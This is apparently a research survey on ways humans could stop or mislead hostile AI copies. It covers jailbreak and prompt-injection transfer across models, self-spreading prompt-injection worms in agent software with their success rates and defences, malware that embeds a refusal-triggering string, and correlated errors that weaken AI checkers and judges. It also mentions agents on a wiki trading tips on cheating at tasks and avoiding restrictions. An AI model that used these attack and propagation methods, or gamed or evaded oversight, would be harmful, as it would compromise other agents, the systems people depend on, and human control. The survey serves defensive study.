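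Attackers had previously tried to persuade AI scanners that a file was safe. This passage was meant to prevent any verdict, in the hope that the scanning software would take a refusal to mean that the model had found nothing. Olejnik's *Hard-stopping AI agent pipelines with prompt-level kill switches* had warned that the test string could similarly end an automated audit in a way that looked like a normal finish.

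JFrog, the security company where Cohen works, gave the file to several models through chatbots, direct connections to the companies' services, an agent and a local computer. Claude's safety filter blocked the analysis in every setting. Google's Gemini chatbot identified the malware, but a filter blocked Gemini's answer when JFrog connected to the service directly. ChatGPT, DeepSeek and a copy of Qwen running locally read the file to the end and reported both the malicious code and the passage meant to stop them.

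The difference between Gemini's two results is good evidence that the weakness was in the filter. In the blocked cases, JFrog also saw the model begin to describe the suspicious code before the filter replaced its answer with a refusal. Identical copies can therefore have an ability and still fail to use it because of the software around them. However, JFrog tested only one file, and the same models might give different results now because companies often adjust their filters.

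This weakness is harder to fix than the test string was. Anthropic could drop the string without losing much, but it can't stop filtering text about weapons without losing the protection the filter provides. Users can reduce the damage by treating a refused check as unfinished. Anthropic's documentation now recommends sending a refused request to a different Claude model, since the same one will usually refuse again. Programs that look for known patterns in code also still catch the malware, according to a passage from Socket's report quoted in *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis* (Schneier, 2026).

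### How far the case meets the five conditions

The test string met condition 1 only for copies running through Anthropic's service without an effective filter of their own. It easily met condition 2 because Anthropic had published the string in its instructions. Humans fighting hostile copies would rarely have such help unless a developer had prepared a stop signal.

The best evidence concerns condition 3. The Wikipedia editor had no access to the agent's computer and needed none, because the agent fetched the text itself. The same short string could stop a chatbot, a coding agent or an automated audit, despite their different instructions and tools. But nobody appears to have counted how many copies it stopped. Reaching most of a large population would require text that spreads by itself or text in places that nearly all the copies visit.

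How long condition 4 held depended on who was defending. The string worked against Claude users in general for months, but the agent on Wikipedia was immune within days of the first attack. Its human operator had to repair it, but among hostile copies, one that had not read the page could repair a halted one.

The string did poorly on condition 5 because it did not damage the copies or change their goals, and a stopped copy could continue in a fresh conversation as long as the string was gone. A simple program could delete the last page each copy had read and restart the copy. The string's most useful property for an attacker was that the stoppage looked like an ordinary fault. Anthropic warns developers that a refusal arrives as a successful response, so a system that checks only for errors will miss it. That confusion delayed the agent on Wikipedia by twelve hours, and humans trying to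 retake a data centre might be able to use a delay of that length.

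## Inputs that defeat several language models at once

The test string stopped only Claude, but other inputs work on models from several developers. In experiments published in 2026, researchers needed fewer than four inputs on average to defeat a group of eight language models that had learned from the same teachers. Copies of one model are even more alike, but an attack that worked on a model once may fail the next time, so copies with identical weights are not always equally vulnerable.

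### Why an attack on one model can work on another

Most of this research uses jailbreaks, inputs that get a model to answer a request its developer trained it to refuse. In the best-known early result, which *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) recounts, Zou and colleagues developed jailbreaks on freely available models in 2023, and some of those jailbreaks also worked on commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

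Gupta and colleagues use a proof to explain why an input that fools one model often fools another. If two networks give the same output for every input, any input that fools one must fool the other, even if they compute their outputs through different internal numbers. Making the same change directly to those internal numbers, however, will usually affect the two networks differently. Separately trained models never match exactly, but similar data and training lead them to similar outputs, so many of the same inputs fool them. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (2025) cites a related explanation, that different models come to rely on the same fragile patterns in their data.

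Gupta and colleagues trained ten image classifiers that differed only in their random starting weights. Altered images that fooled one network fooled the others about as often or slightly less, but changes to one network's internal numbers rarely fooled the others. Text attacks on larger models were less predictable. The same jailbreak could work every time on one new model and never on another, and it tended to work better on models that contained the same language model as those used to create it.

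If similarity between models causes jailbreaks to transfer, similar models should share more of them. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, gave each of 20 models 10,329 jailbreak prompts and collected ten responses to every prompt. They counted two models as similar if harmless questions that were close together in one model's representations were also close together in the other's. In highly similar pairs, a jailbreak's strength on one model always predicted its success on the other well. Some dissimilar pairs shared jailbreaks too. Wertheizer, Himelstein and colleagues (2026), in *AnchorRep*, used a different measure of similarity and found that its correlation with transfer was 0.91 within model families but −0.34 between families. Similarity therefore seems to explain transfer much better within families than between them.

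Angell and colleagues also made models more alike by training one to imitate another's answers to 52,000 harmless instructions. Jailbreaks developed on the imitation then worked better on the original than jailbreaks developed on the same model before this training. Humans without a copy of a hostile model might therefore be able to build a useful stand-in from ordinary conversations with it. This would take far fewer examples than Wang and colleagues expected to need to imitate KataGo.

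Hostile copies could try to make themselves less similar to the models humans use to develop attacks. Wertheizer and colleagues trained Mistral-7B to represent harmful requests differently from a model of another family, which cut the success rate of attacks developed on other models from 36% to 1.1%. The training took less than half an hour on one graphics processor. It protected models less well against attacks developed directly on the retrained version. One such attack still worked on 42% of requests to a retrained Llama model, compared with 50% before the training. An up-to-date copy would therefore be the most useful to humans for developing attacks, as it was with KataGo.

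### Attacks on strong and weak models

Jailbreaks test whether a model follows its safety training, which hostile copies might already have discarded. Humans would more often want to make a copy act against its own side's interests. A closer test of this is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email, file or web page that an agent reads while working for someone else.

Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, ran a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to attack 13 models. These included Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all since superseded. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and its final answer gave the user no sign of it. Success rates ranged from 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

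The researchers then tried 2,679 of the successful attacks on every model. The 44 attacks that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, worked 44% to 81% of the time on each of the others. Attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL, one of the least resistant, never worked on Claude Opus 4.5. If a hostile AI were more resistant than any model humans still controlled, attacks developed on the weaker models might not work on it.

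One template, with small changes of wording, worked on nine models and in 21 of the 41 scenarios. Such attacks seem to be a minority. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that most attacks in an earlier competition were tailored to one model and one task, although a significant subset worked across several. Dziemian and colleagues also warn that participants could adapt a successful attack for other models, which may make transfer look more common than it is.

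### How many inputs it takes to defeat a group

Success rates for single attacks do not show how many different attacks it would take to defeat a whole group. Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues (2026), in *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness*, propose a measure of this. Systemic adversarial robustness, or SAR, is the smallest number of distinct inputs that together defeat a chosen share of a pool of models, divided by the size of the pool. For a pool of $M$ models and a chosen share $1-\delta$,

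$$\mathrm{SAR}_{1-\delta} = \frac{1}{M}\,\min\Bigl\{\,|V| : \Bigl|\bigcup_{x \in V} C(x)\Bigr| \ge (1-\delta)M \Bigr\}.$$

Here $C(x)$ is the set of models that input $x$ defeats, and $V$ is a set of inputs chosen from those the attacker is allowed to use.

Suppose one input defeats five models in a pool of eight, a second defeats two of the rest, a third defeats the last one, and no two inputs together defeat all eight. SAR is then 3/8 for the whole pool but only 1/8 for half the pool, because the first input alone defeats more than half the models.

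Eight identical copies with the same context and no randomness respond to any input in the same way. If an input defeats one of them, it defeats them all, and SAR is 1/8. For 300 million such copies, it would be one in 300 million. SAR is 1 for eight models that each need a separate attack. It is also defined as 1 if no set of inputs reaches the chosen share, so eight copies with no flaws would get the same score as eight models with unrelated flaws.

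Finding the smallest number of inputs that defeats every model is impractical for large models. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues instead search for an input that defeats as many models as possible, set those models aside, and repeat the search on the rest. The resulting number of inputs is an upper bound, since a better attack or a better choice of inputs might need fewer. For a pool of eight models, the method could use up to $1 + \ln 8$ (about three) times as many inputs as necessary, even if every search found the best possible input.

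The first test of the measure used three pools of 20 networks that recognise handwritten digits. The networks in the first pool differed only in their starting weights, those in the second also differed in their training data and settings, and those in the third differed in design as well. When the attacker could make only small changes to an image, SAR was much higher in the pool with varied designs than in the other two. That pool's networks were also slightly more accurate, so some of the difference may come from stronger members rather than their variety.

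### Learning from the same teacher

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues tested whether distillation (training on another model's outputs) spreads flaws by further training the 20 digit networks with varied designs on 240,000 images labelled by a single teacher network. This made the networks' weaknesses more alike. Defeating 85% of the pool then took substantially fewer inputs, although attacks on individual networks succeeded about as often as before.

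The main experiments used two pools of language models. The larger pool had eight models from five developers: three from Alibaba's Qwen3 series, two of Nvidia's Nemotron models, and one each from IBM, OpenAI and Zhipu. The smaller had five Qwen models and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers trained both pools on answers from DeepSeek-R1 and then on answers from Claude Opus 4.6 (4.5 according to the paper's appendix). They measured SAR at each stage, and multiplying it by the size of the pool gives the mean number of inputs:

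| Stage | All eight models | Half of the eight | All six models | Half of the six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original models | 5.41 | 2.04 | 3.26 | 1.22 |
| After training on DeepSeek-R1's answers | 4.07 | 1.49 | 3.07 | 1.21 |
| After further training on Claude's answers | 3.82 | 1.40 | 1.73 | 1.01 |

These are averages over 100 harmful requests. A model counted as defeated if it gave a harmful answer, even without an attack. If the researchers never defeated the whole pool on a request, that request counted as needing one input per model. The fall from 5.41 to 3.82 could therefore have more than one cause. For instance, the mean would be 5.41 if the attacks never defeated the whole pool on 57% of requests and needed two inputs on each of the others. If the 57% then fell to 30%, the mean would be 3.82, even though the other requests still needed two inputs each.

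The further training may also have weakened the models individually. In a different pool, which had ten small language models, SAR for 85% of the pool fell by 15.0% during distillation, while individual resistance to attack fell by 5.3%. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues interpret the larger fall as a sign of growing shared risk. But the two percentages are hard to compare, because a single resistant model can keep a whole pool's SAR at 1 until that model weakens. Testing a pool whose members each learned from a different teacher would help separate individual weakening from shared risk, but the paper reports no such comparison. The six original models in the smaller pool also had no safety training, so their results are little guide to how distillation affects a model that refuses reliably.

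The digit networks are the clearest evidence that learning from the same teacher gives models the same flaws, and the language models add weaker support. Hostile copies that trained a successor on their own outputs might pass on their flaws too. They could avoid this by training it on other data, but that might make it harder to pass on their abilities and aims.

### When the same attack meets the same model twice

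Researchers have long treated identical copies of a model as equally vulnerable. This is true of image classifiers, which receive an image and return a label. *Mitigating Adversarial Attacks by Distributing Different Copies to Different Users* (2021) says that an adversarial input found on one copy of a classifier will always work on every other copy. Copies of a language model, however, can respond differently to the same adversarial input because of sampling and context.

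Dziemian and colleagues tested repeatability most directly, by rerunning successful attacks on the same models in the same scenarios. On the Claude and GPT models, at least half of the attacks worked again, but many did not. Some of the failures may reflect how the researchers collected the attacks, because participants could retry an attack and submit it only after it worked. In some scenarios, another AI model simulated the output of the agent's tools, which added variation from outside the model under attack.

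To isolate the effect of random choice, *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) tested four small models on 876 harmful requests, 20 times each. The tests varied the random numbers used to choose words and the temperature, which controls how much randomness enters each choice. For 18 to 28% of requests, depending on the model, the outcome changed at least once between refusal, partial help and full compliance. At the highest temperature, an average of 93 to 96% of a model's responses to a request still matched the most common outcome. But the models mostly refused these plain requests. An attack that only just overcomes a model's training would probably divide the copies more evenly.

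At a temperature of zero, the software always picks the most probable next fragment of text, so copies with the same input should write the same thing. Larsen still saw the outcome change on 5 to 12% of requests, partly because the AI model that graded the answers was inconsistent. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) gives another reason, which is that servers process several users' requests together, and the size of the batch can change the order in which a computer adds numbers and so how it rounds them. This can change the model's choice when two fragments are almost equally probable, according to *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026). *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) reports that the effect is negligible for fragments with a probability near 0 or 1 but significant between 0.2 and 0.8. An attack that makes a model almost certain of its next words should therefore affect every copy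 that reads it in the same context.

This variation can be turned into the correlation $\rho$ from the earlier calculation about a million copies. Suppose humans pick one attack from a collection and send it to copies with the same context. If $P$ is the chance that the chosen attack works on any one copy, with mean $m$ across the collection, then

$$\rho = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(P)}{m(1-m)}.$$

If half the attacks always work and half never do, $\rho$ is 1. If half work 80% of the time and half work 20% of the time, the average success rate is still 50%, but $\rho$ is 0.36. If every attack works exactly half the time, $\rho$ is 0, and any attack will stop about half the copies.

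Copies might lower $\rho$ by raising their temperature. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) reports that more randomness left the average success rate of a single attempt unchanged, but made each request less likely to succeed every time or fail every time. That would protect a population from losing every copy to one delivery, but it would also help an attacker who could keep trying. In one test at a very high temperature, 83% of harmful requests without a jailbreak got a harmful answer at least once in 50 attempts.

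### Different instructions and histories

Repeating an attack helps much less if a copy resists it because of its context. If 30% of copies have instructions that fully protect them, repeating the attack can stop at most the other 70%.

Wording each copy's instructions differently may not protect copies much. *TRAP* (2025) tested an attack on AI agents' choices under several versions of their instructions, and the attack's success rate changed by only one or two percentage points on average. The versions were paraphrases, however, and a warning about the attack might have had more effect.

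Copies could also vary their instructions in ways an attacker cannot predict. Some attacks imitate the markers that separate an agent's instructions from outside text. In *Strengthening Polymorphic Prompt Assembling*, Dorzhiev and Liu (2026) generate new markers for every request, so an attacker who learns one set can use it only against that request. Generating the markers takes a few millionths of a second and requires no retraining, but it would do little against an attack that works without them.

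A copy's conversation history may matter more than the wording of its instructions. In *Old Habits Die Hard*, Simhi, Barez and colleagues (2026) gave three models series of related harmful requests. After refusing one request, the models refused the next about 90% of the time. After answering one, they refused the next only about a third of the time. The comparison probably exaggerates the effect of history, because the researchers placed similar requests next to each other, and a model that refuses one would tend to refuse a similar one anyway. But *State-Dependent Safety Failures in Multi-Turn Language Model Interaction* (2026) reports that adding a refusal earlier in a conversation made models less likely to comply with an unchanged final request.

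*Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) found that models that had refused at first became much more likely to comply as the user persisted. *When Refusals Fail* (2025) found that agents' refusal rates shifted unpredictably with the length, type and position of the text in their context. Copies that had been working on different tasks for weeks could therefore differ considerably in their resistance to the same attack. Each failed delivery would also become part of a copy's history, whereas the earlier calculation about repeated deliveries assumed that failures left no trace.

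Humans might be able to predict which copies remained vulnerable. In *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models*, Helm, Liu and Yang (2026) compared 79 models by their answers to a small set of questions and used the results to estimate how easily each could be jailbroken. Harmless questions were about as informative as harmful ones. The researchers also treated one small model with 100 different sets of instructions as 100 separate systems.

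SAR could also be measured for copies of one model by treating each context as a member of the pool. A result near the minimum would mean that one input works in almost every context, and a higher result would mean that humans need several inputs even though the copies share the same weights. Nobody appears to have published this measurement for a large population of working agents with varied instructions, memories and tasks.

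## Instructions that spread from agent to agent

Some messages make an AI agent obey the sender and also pass the message on to other agents. An attacker with such a message needs to reach only one copy, because the copies then pass it to one another. That would largely meet condition 3, that humans can deliver an attack to most of the copies. In a 2024 simulation, an altered image spread this way to 96% of about a million agents, and in 2026 researchers made written messages spread through agent software that thousands of people use. Such messages can also work on agents built on different models, including the ones humans rely on.

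### One image and a million agents

In *Agent Smith*, Gu, Zheng and colleagues (2024) simulated agents that talk in pairs about images. Each agent has a name and personality, a record of its recent conversations, and an album of up to ten images. In every round, the software randomly splits the agents into questioners and answerers and pairs them up. The questioner picks an image from its album and asks about it. The answerer replies and saves the image in its own album, so images travel from agent to agent.

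The researchers altered one image so that agents tended to pick it from their albums and agents that saw it produced a harmful sentence chosen in advance. They had access to the model's weights and records of earlier conversations. They placed the image in some of the albums and did nothing more.

In the largest run, 96% of 1,048,576 agents were producing the harmful sentence by round 22. The paper's first figure describes an outbreak starting from a single agent, but the researchers put the image into 1,024 albums at the start to save computing time.

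The million agents all shared one small model, LLaVA-1.5, and eight graphics processors ran their conversations for nearly a month. Each agent was in effect a stored profile, a conversation record and an album, which the software loaded when that agent's turn came. This is still a reasonable test of copies with the same weights and different contexts. But the contexts differed much less than those of agents that had spent weeks on different jobs, and the researchers turned off random sampling.

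### When an outbreak grows and when it dies out

Gu and colleagues describe the spread with a standard epidemic model. Let $c_t$ be the share of agents that carry the image after $t$ rounds. Let $\beta$ be the chance that an infected questioner passes the image to a clean answerer, and let $\gamma$ be the chance that an infected agent loses it in a given round, for instance because newer images push it out of the album. Then

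$$c_{t+1} = c_t + \frac{\beta}{2}\,c_t(1-c_t) - \gamma c_t.$$

The $\beta$ is halved because an agent asks the questions only half the time. Early in an outbreak, each infected agent infects $\beta/2$ others per round and stays infected for about $1/\gamma$ rounds, so it infects about $\beta/(2\gamma)$ others in total. If that number is 1 or less, the outbreak dies out. If it is more than 1, the infected share roughly follows a logistic curve:

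$$c_t = \frac{K}{1 + (K/c_0 - 1)\,e^{-rt}}, \qquad K = 1 - \frac{2\gamma}{\beta}, \qquad r = \frac{\beta}{2} - \gamma.$$

The infection grows exponentially at first, slows as clean agents become scarce, and levels off at $K$. With $\beta = 0.8$ and $\gamma = 0.1$, for example, 75% of the agents end up infected. If the agents could raise $\gamma$ to 0.4, the infection would disappear.

The model fits the largest run closely. With $\beta = 1$, no recovery and one in every 1,024 agents infected at the start, the first formula predicts that 96.3% will be infected by round 22, and Gu and colleagues measured 96.2%. Starting from a single infected agent, the same formula would take about 39 rounds to reach that share.

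A simpler example shows why population size matters so little. If the number of infected agents doubles every round, and we ignore the growing shortage of clean agents, one infected agent becomes $2^{20}$, or 1,048,576, after 20 rounds. After nine more rounds, the number passes the 300 million copies in Karnofsky's scenario.

Forgetting slowed the outbreak but did not stop it. In tests with 256 agents, cutting the album from ten images to two reduced the share infected at round 16 from 78–90% to 44–56%. The infection still reached 90% of the agents about seven rounds later.

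For messages that many agents read, Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, use an even simpler formula. If $k$ agents read each message, and each reader has a chance $p$ of obeying it and passing it on, one infected agent infects $R = kp$ others on average. An outbreak can take off only if $R$ is above 1. With ten readers and a 5% success rate, $R$ is 0.5, and the infection reaches two agents on average, counting the first. At a 20% success rate, $R$ is 2, but the outbreak can still fail by bad luck. Wang and Saxena calculate the chance of this, $q$, as the smallest solution of

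$$q = (1 - p + pq)^k,$$

which here is about 16%. An attacker who began with five separate copies would reduce it to about one in 10,000.

### Messages in plain text

Gu and colleagues also tried to start an outbreak with written instructions, but these infected no agents. Other researchers had more success with stronger language models. One early example is Morris II, named after a worm that spread across the internet in 1988. As Wang and Saxena describe it, the attacker emails instructions to someone whose AI assistant looks up old emails when it writes new ones. The assistant finds the attacker's email, leaks private data and forwards the instructions to other people's assistants.

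Lee and Tiwari (2024), in *Prompt Infection*, tested chains of agents in which one reads a document and passes its work to the next. When each agent saw only part of the earlier conversation, an ordinary malicious instruction rarely got past the second agent. An instruction that also told each agent to repeat it got further, but succeeded about 20% less often than when every agent could read the whole conversation.

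The attacks succeeded more often against GPT-4o than against the older, weaker GPT-3.5, even though GPT-4o was better at recognising them. When GPT-4o failed to spread the infection, it had ignored the message in 66% of cases, compared with 9% for GPT-3.5. But once GPT-4o accepted a message, it carried out the instructions in it accurately, while GPT-3.5 often garbled the message or did nothing useful with it. A hostile population of very capable AI copies might likewise be hard to infect but good at spreading any infection that took hold.

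Lee and Tiwari also simulated a small town of GPT-4o agents that met in random pairs. One infected agent infected all the others in about 5 turns in a town of 10 and about 11 turns in a town of 50. The agents remembered only what they rated as important, and the infectious message worked partly because it got them to give it the highest rating. Without that effect, the infection died out after 3 turns.

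Simple defences did little on their own. Labelling each message with the sending agent's name lowered the attacks' success rate by only 5%. Marking outside text with a special symbol stopped every attack until the researchers adapted the message, after which 76% succeeded. The two defences together stopped all the attacks, but Lee and Tiwari wrote those attacks by hand and warn that automatically generated ones can get past such defences.

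### A worm in real agent software

OpenClaw, the assistant formerly called Clawdbot, had more than 40,000 active installations in April 2026. Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *AgentWorm*, tested a self-spreading attack on an unmodified version of it in an isolated network. A successful attack had to get an agent to add the attacker's instructions to its own permanent ones, carry them out after a restart, and send them to another agent. The infected agent could try up to three times to persuade each new one. The attack succeeded in 63% of 2,250 trials, but the rate depended heavily on the model:

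| Model running the agent | Success on the first attempt | Success within three attempts |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 62% | 84% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 54% | 78% |
| GLM-5 | 48% | 56% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 46% | 56% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 22% | 40% |

The instructions also spread more reliably when agents recommended an infected add-on to one another. This succeeded 82% of the time, compared with 55% when agents sent the instructions directly and 51% when they shared a link. In tests limited to chains of five agents, the add-on reached 4.8 agents on average, while directly sent instructions reached 3.0. Each agent slightly reworded the directly sent instructions, making them vaguer and less commanding as they spread, whereas an add-on or web page stays the same however many agents pass it on.

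Once an agent had accepted the instructions, it never removed them by itself. They survived five restarts in all 90 trials that tested this.

Written warnings helped only partly. The most specific ones, which told agents not to change their own instructions when others asked, reduced the attack's success rate from 65% to 37%. Blocking the commands that the attack tried to run stopped the damage but hardly affected the spread, so agents passed on the worm without showing signs of infection. Only sandboxing stopped the worm completely, which is why *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) calls it "not literally unstoppable". Sandboxing runs the agent's tools in a temporary space that the software later discards, so the agent cannot permanently change its own instructions.

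However, OpenClaw's users apparently weren't using sandboxing, even though it was already available and completely stops this worm. Zhang and colleagues found 82 readable settings files on a public code site, and none had sandboxing turned on.

Zhang and colleagues also projected how the worm might spread among 40,000 agents if each contacted five others per cycle. If people cleaned up 5% of the infected agents each cycle, about 95% or more of all agents would end up infected, even if they all ran on the most resistant model. If people cleaned up half of the infected agents each cycle, between 37% and 58% of all agents would stay infected, depending on the model. These figures are probably too high because the projection treats every contact as equally likely to succeed, whereas real channels are full of other messages and people who might notice something odd.

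### Outbreaks outside the laboratory

There seems to be no recorded outbreak of a self-copying message among AI agents in 2026. The closest known cases come from tests. OpenAI disclosed in September that GPT-Red, an automated attacker, had found messages that made OpenAI's models copy the text into their own emails and files. Cross (2026) reports in *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* that OpenAI saw no effect outside simulated tools.

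According to CBINEWS's *AI版蠕虫攻击现身* (2026), the vulnerable models were GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.5, and in each case an attacker built on the same model found the messages. OpenAI is now training its future models to resist them. Hostile copies could do the same, although attempts to repair KataGo suggest that such training would stop known messages more reliably than new ones.

Agents already leave messages for one another in public places. 凤凰网 summarises a Reuters report that OpenAI's agents made more than 15,000 edits to a German programmers' wiki, where they exchanged tips on cheating at tasks and avoiding restrictions. A worm could spread through a site like this, which many agents both read and edit, though nobody had planted one there.

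### Same weights or same habits

A message might spread through a population of agents because they have the same weights, or because they share software and habits, such as keeping their instructions in a file they can edit and following messages that sound official.

The altered image's effect depended mostly on the model's weights, because Gu and colleagues designed it for a particular model. But when they designed an image for both LLaVA-1.5 and another model, InstructBLIP, and ran half the agents on each, it infected nearly all of them. Mixing two models therefore gave little protection against an attacker who had both.

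The text worms depended more on the models' habits. Zhang and colleagues infected agents running on models from five developers, without access to any of the models' weights. Differences in agent software hindered the attack more than differences between models. The original attack failed on Hermes Agent, a separate program that loads its add-ons differently. An adapted version succeeded in 57% of trials, compared with 91% for the same attack route on OpenClaw.

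In *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms*, Zha and Wang (2026) spread a message through a chain of three agents running on different software, without adapting the message at each step. They conclude that the weakness comes mainly from how people build agents, and report that GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash both complied every time. But these are small, older models, and Zhang and colleagues found large differences between stronger ones.

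A mixed population may therefore slow a worm without stopping it. At the success rates in the table, an infected agent that contacts five others would infect an average of 4.2 if all the agents ran on MiniMax-M2.5, 2.0 if they all ran on Kimi-K2.5, and 3.1 if half ran on each. If the Kimi half were immune instead, the average would be 2.1, and the worm would still spread through the MiniMax half.

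Identical weights still help the attacker in one way, because humans with a copy of the model could measure beforehand how often it obeys a message and passes it on.

### A worm against hostile copies

A copy that stops as soon as it reads a message cannot pass it on, a problem the experiments mostly avoided. Anthropic's test string halted Claude at once, so it could not have spread by itself. A worm meant to disable the copies would have to leave each one working until it had infected others, and only then stop it. A longer delay would let the worm spread further but give the copies more time to notice it.

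Copies could refuse to obey anyone except other copies, but this would protect them only from the first infection. Once one copy was infected, its messages would come from a real copy and would carry a valid signature if the copies used signatures. Labelling had only a weak effect in Lee and Tiwari's tests, which suggests that knowing who sent a message helps little if the sender is infected.

A stricter rule might work. Zha and Wang propose software that tracks text from untrusted sources and stops any agent that has read such text from sending messages, changing its memory or running commands. It blocked every attack they tried on one agent program, and they prove that it prevents this kind of spread as long as it tracks all such text. But copies could hardly work together if they treated one another's messages as untrusted, and exempting those messages could let one infected copy infect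 the rest.

Wang and Saxena argue that no patch can remove the weakness, because following instructions is what makes agents useful. That is probably true, but the copies could stop an outbreak without removing the weakness. If five copies read each message, an outbreak dies out when the worm's success rate is below 20%. The safe rate falls as more copies read each message. If 1,000 copies read every message, even a 0.2% success rate would let a worm spread.

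### The danger to human systems

Humans also rely on AI agents that read email, web pages and messages from other agents. A worm released against hostile copies could spread to agents in hospitals or power companies if those agents shared a channel with the copies. The results across different models suggest that the worm could infect these agents even if they ran on a different model from the copies.

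Hostile copies could also release their own worm, and they might benefit more than humans from such an exchange. The OpenClaw settings suggest that many human users would not have turned on the defence that works, just as many SQL Server owners had not installed the patch that would have stopped Slammer. Copies with a common aim, by contrast, could change their settings everywhere as soon as they saw the need. They could also spread without relying on other agents to obey a message. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) tested an AI agent that uses faulty software to break into other computers and starts running there.

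Humans could reduce the risk by keeping their most important agents off any channel that hostile copies can write to, and by turning on sandboxing before a conflict begins. They would also need a way to run essential services without AI agents for a while, because shutting down infected agents is the surest way to stop them spreading a message.

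## Errors of judgement that copies share

Misleading the copies might serve humans better than halting them, because a halted copy is easy to notice, while a mistaken one may keep working. Copies with the same blind spot can all reach the same false conclusion, and comparing answers may make them more confident in it instead of exposing the error. In the most direct test so far, the combined answers from thirty runs of one model were hardly more accurate than those from a single run. But a shared error helps humans only if humans don't make it too, and only until the copies check their conclusion against something other than each other's answers.

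### What a vote among copies is worth

Suppose 11 copies vote on yes-or-no questions, and each copy is wrong 20% of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong only when at least six copies err on the same question. The probability of that is

$$\sum_{k=6}^{11}\binom{11}{k}\,0.2^k\,0.8^{11-k} \approx 1.2\%.$$

With 101 copies it falls below one in ten billion.

Now suppose the copies share a blind spot that covers a fifth of the questions. Each copy is wrong 90% of the time on those questions and 2.5% of the time on the rest, so its overall error rate is still 20%. The majority gets almost every question in the blind spot wrong and almost every other question right, so it is wrong about 20% of the time, whether 11 copies vote or 300 million.

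*Odds Law* (2026) proves the general rule that, as the number of voters grows, the majority's error rate approaches the share of questions on which each voter is more likely to be wrong than right. If the copies were wrong only 45% of the time in their blind spot, a large enough vote would still find the right answer. At 90%, voting increases the error rate in the blind spot, because a single copy is right one time in ten and a large majority is almost never right.

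The copies could require more than a majority. If all 11 had to agree, this would block about 69% of the false conclusions in the blind spot, but also about 24% of the correct conclusions elsewhere. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) likewise finds that shared errors can change which threshold is best, though they leave some error no matter how large the committee is.

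### One copy checking another

Checking fails for the same reason. If two models wrongly accept false claims at rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, and their errors have correlation $\rho$, the chance that both accept the same false claim is

$$p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}.$$

If two copies each accept 10% of false claims and their errors are independent, 1% of false claims get past both, so the second copy catches nine in ten of the first one's mistakes. If their errors have a correlation of 0.9, 9.1% get past both, and the second copy catches fewer than one in ten of the first one's mistakes.

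Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) use this formula in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* to study pairs drawn from 15 models, which judged true and false claims from five datasets. After the researchers corrected for the models' tendency to answer yes, as many as 37% of the claims that both models in a pair accepted were false. Choosing a checker from another model family helped little. When the researchers read the models' judgements from their internal activity, the correlation was 0.36 within families and 0.26 between them, but the rate at which both models accepted a false claim fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With a second method of reading the activity, that rate rose slightly.

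Some shared errors are detectable without knowing the truth. A model that accepts both "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" and "Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two" must be wrong about one of them. Copies could search for such contradictions, but if they accept the false statement and reject the true one, their answers look just like confident, correct ones. The search would therefore miss a deception that gave the copies consistent false beliefs.

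### How often different models make the same mistake

Most of the evidence on shared errors compares different models. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, studied more than 350 models on multiple-choice questions and on matching CVs to jobs. On one set of questions, answered by 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random among the three wrong options. On another set, answered by 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% at random. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that random choice is a low standard, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others.

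Models from the same company, or with the same underlying design, had more errors in common. So did more accurate models, even if they came from different companies. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, although neither company had announced a connection. Humans who counted product names could therefore underestimate how similar the models in an AI population were.

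Kim and colleagues also used models to mark other models' answers. The judges gave weaker models too much credit because they accepted wrong answers that matched their own. They also marked down stronger models for correct answers to questions the judges had got wrong. Likewise, a copy that recognised a deception might fail to convince the other copies.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured similarity in a way that allows for accuracy. Two very accurate models agree often simply because both are usually right, so the measure subtracts that expected agreement:

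$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{observed}} - c_{\text{expected}}}{1 - c_{\text{expected}}}.$$

Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time on four-option questions would agree on about 81% of them. If they agree on 91%, $\kappa$, which measures agreement beyond what their accuracy predicts, is about 0.5. Goel and colleagues compared 130 models with others of similar accuracy from different developers, and found that $\kappa$ rose with capability. All nine models they used as judges also favoured models similar to themselves, even after allowing for accuracy.

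A panel of different models has fewer independent opinions than members. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that nine AI judges were worth about 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote of 15 models got 84.3% of questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions.

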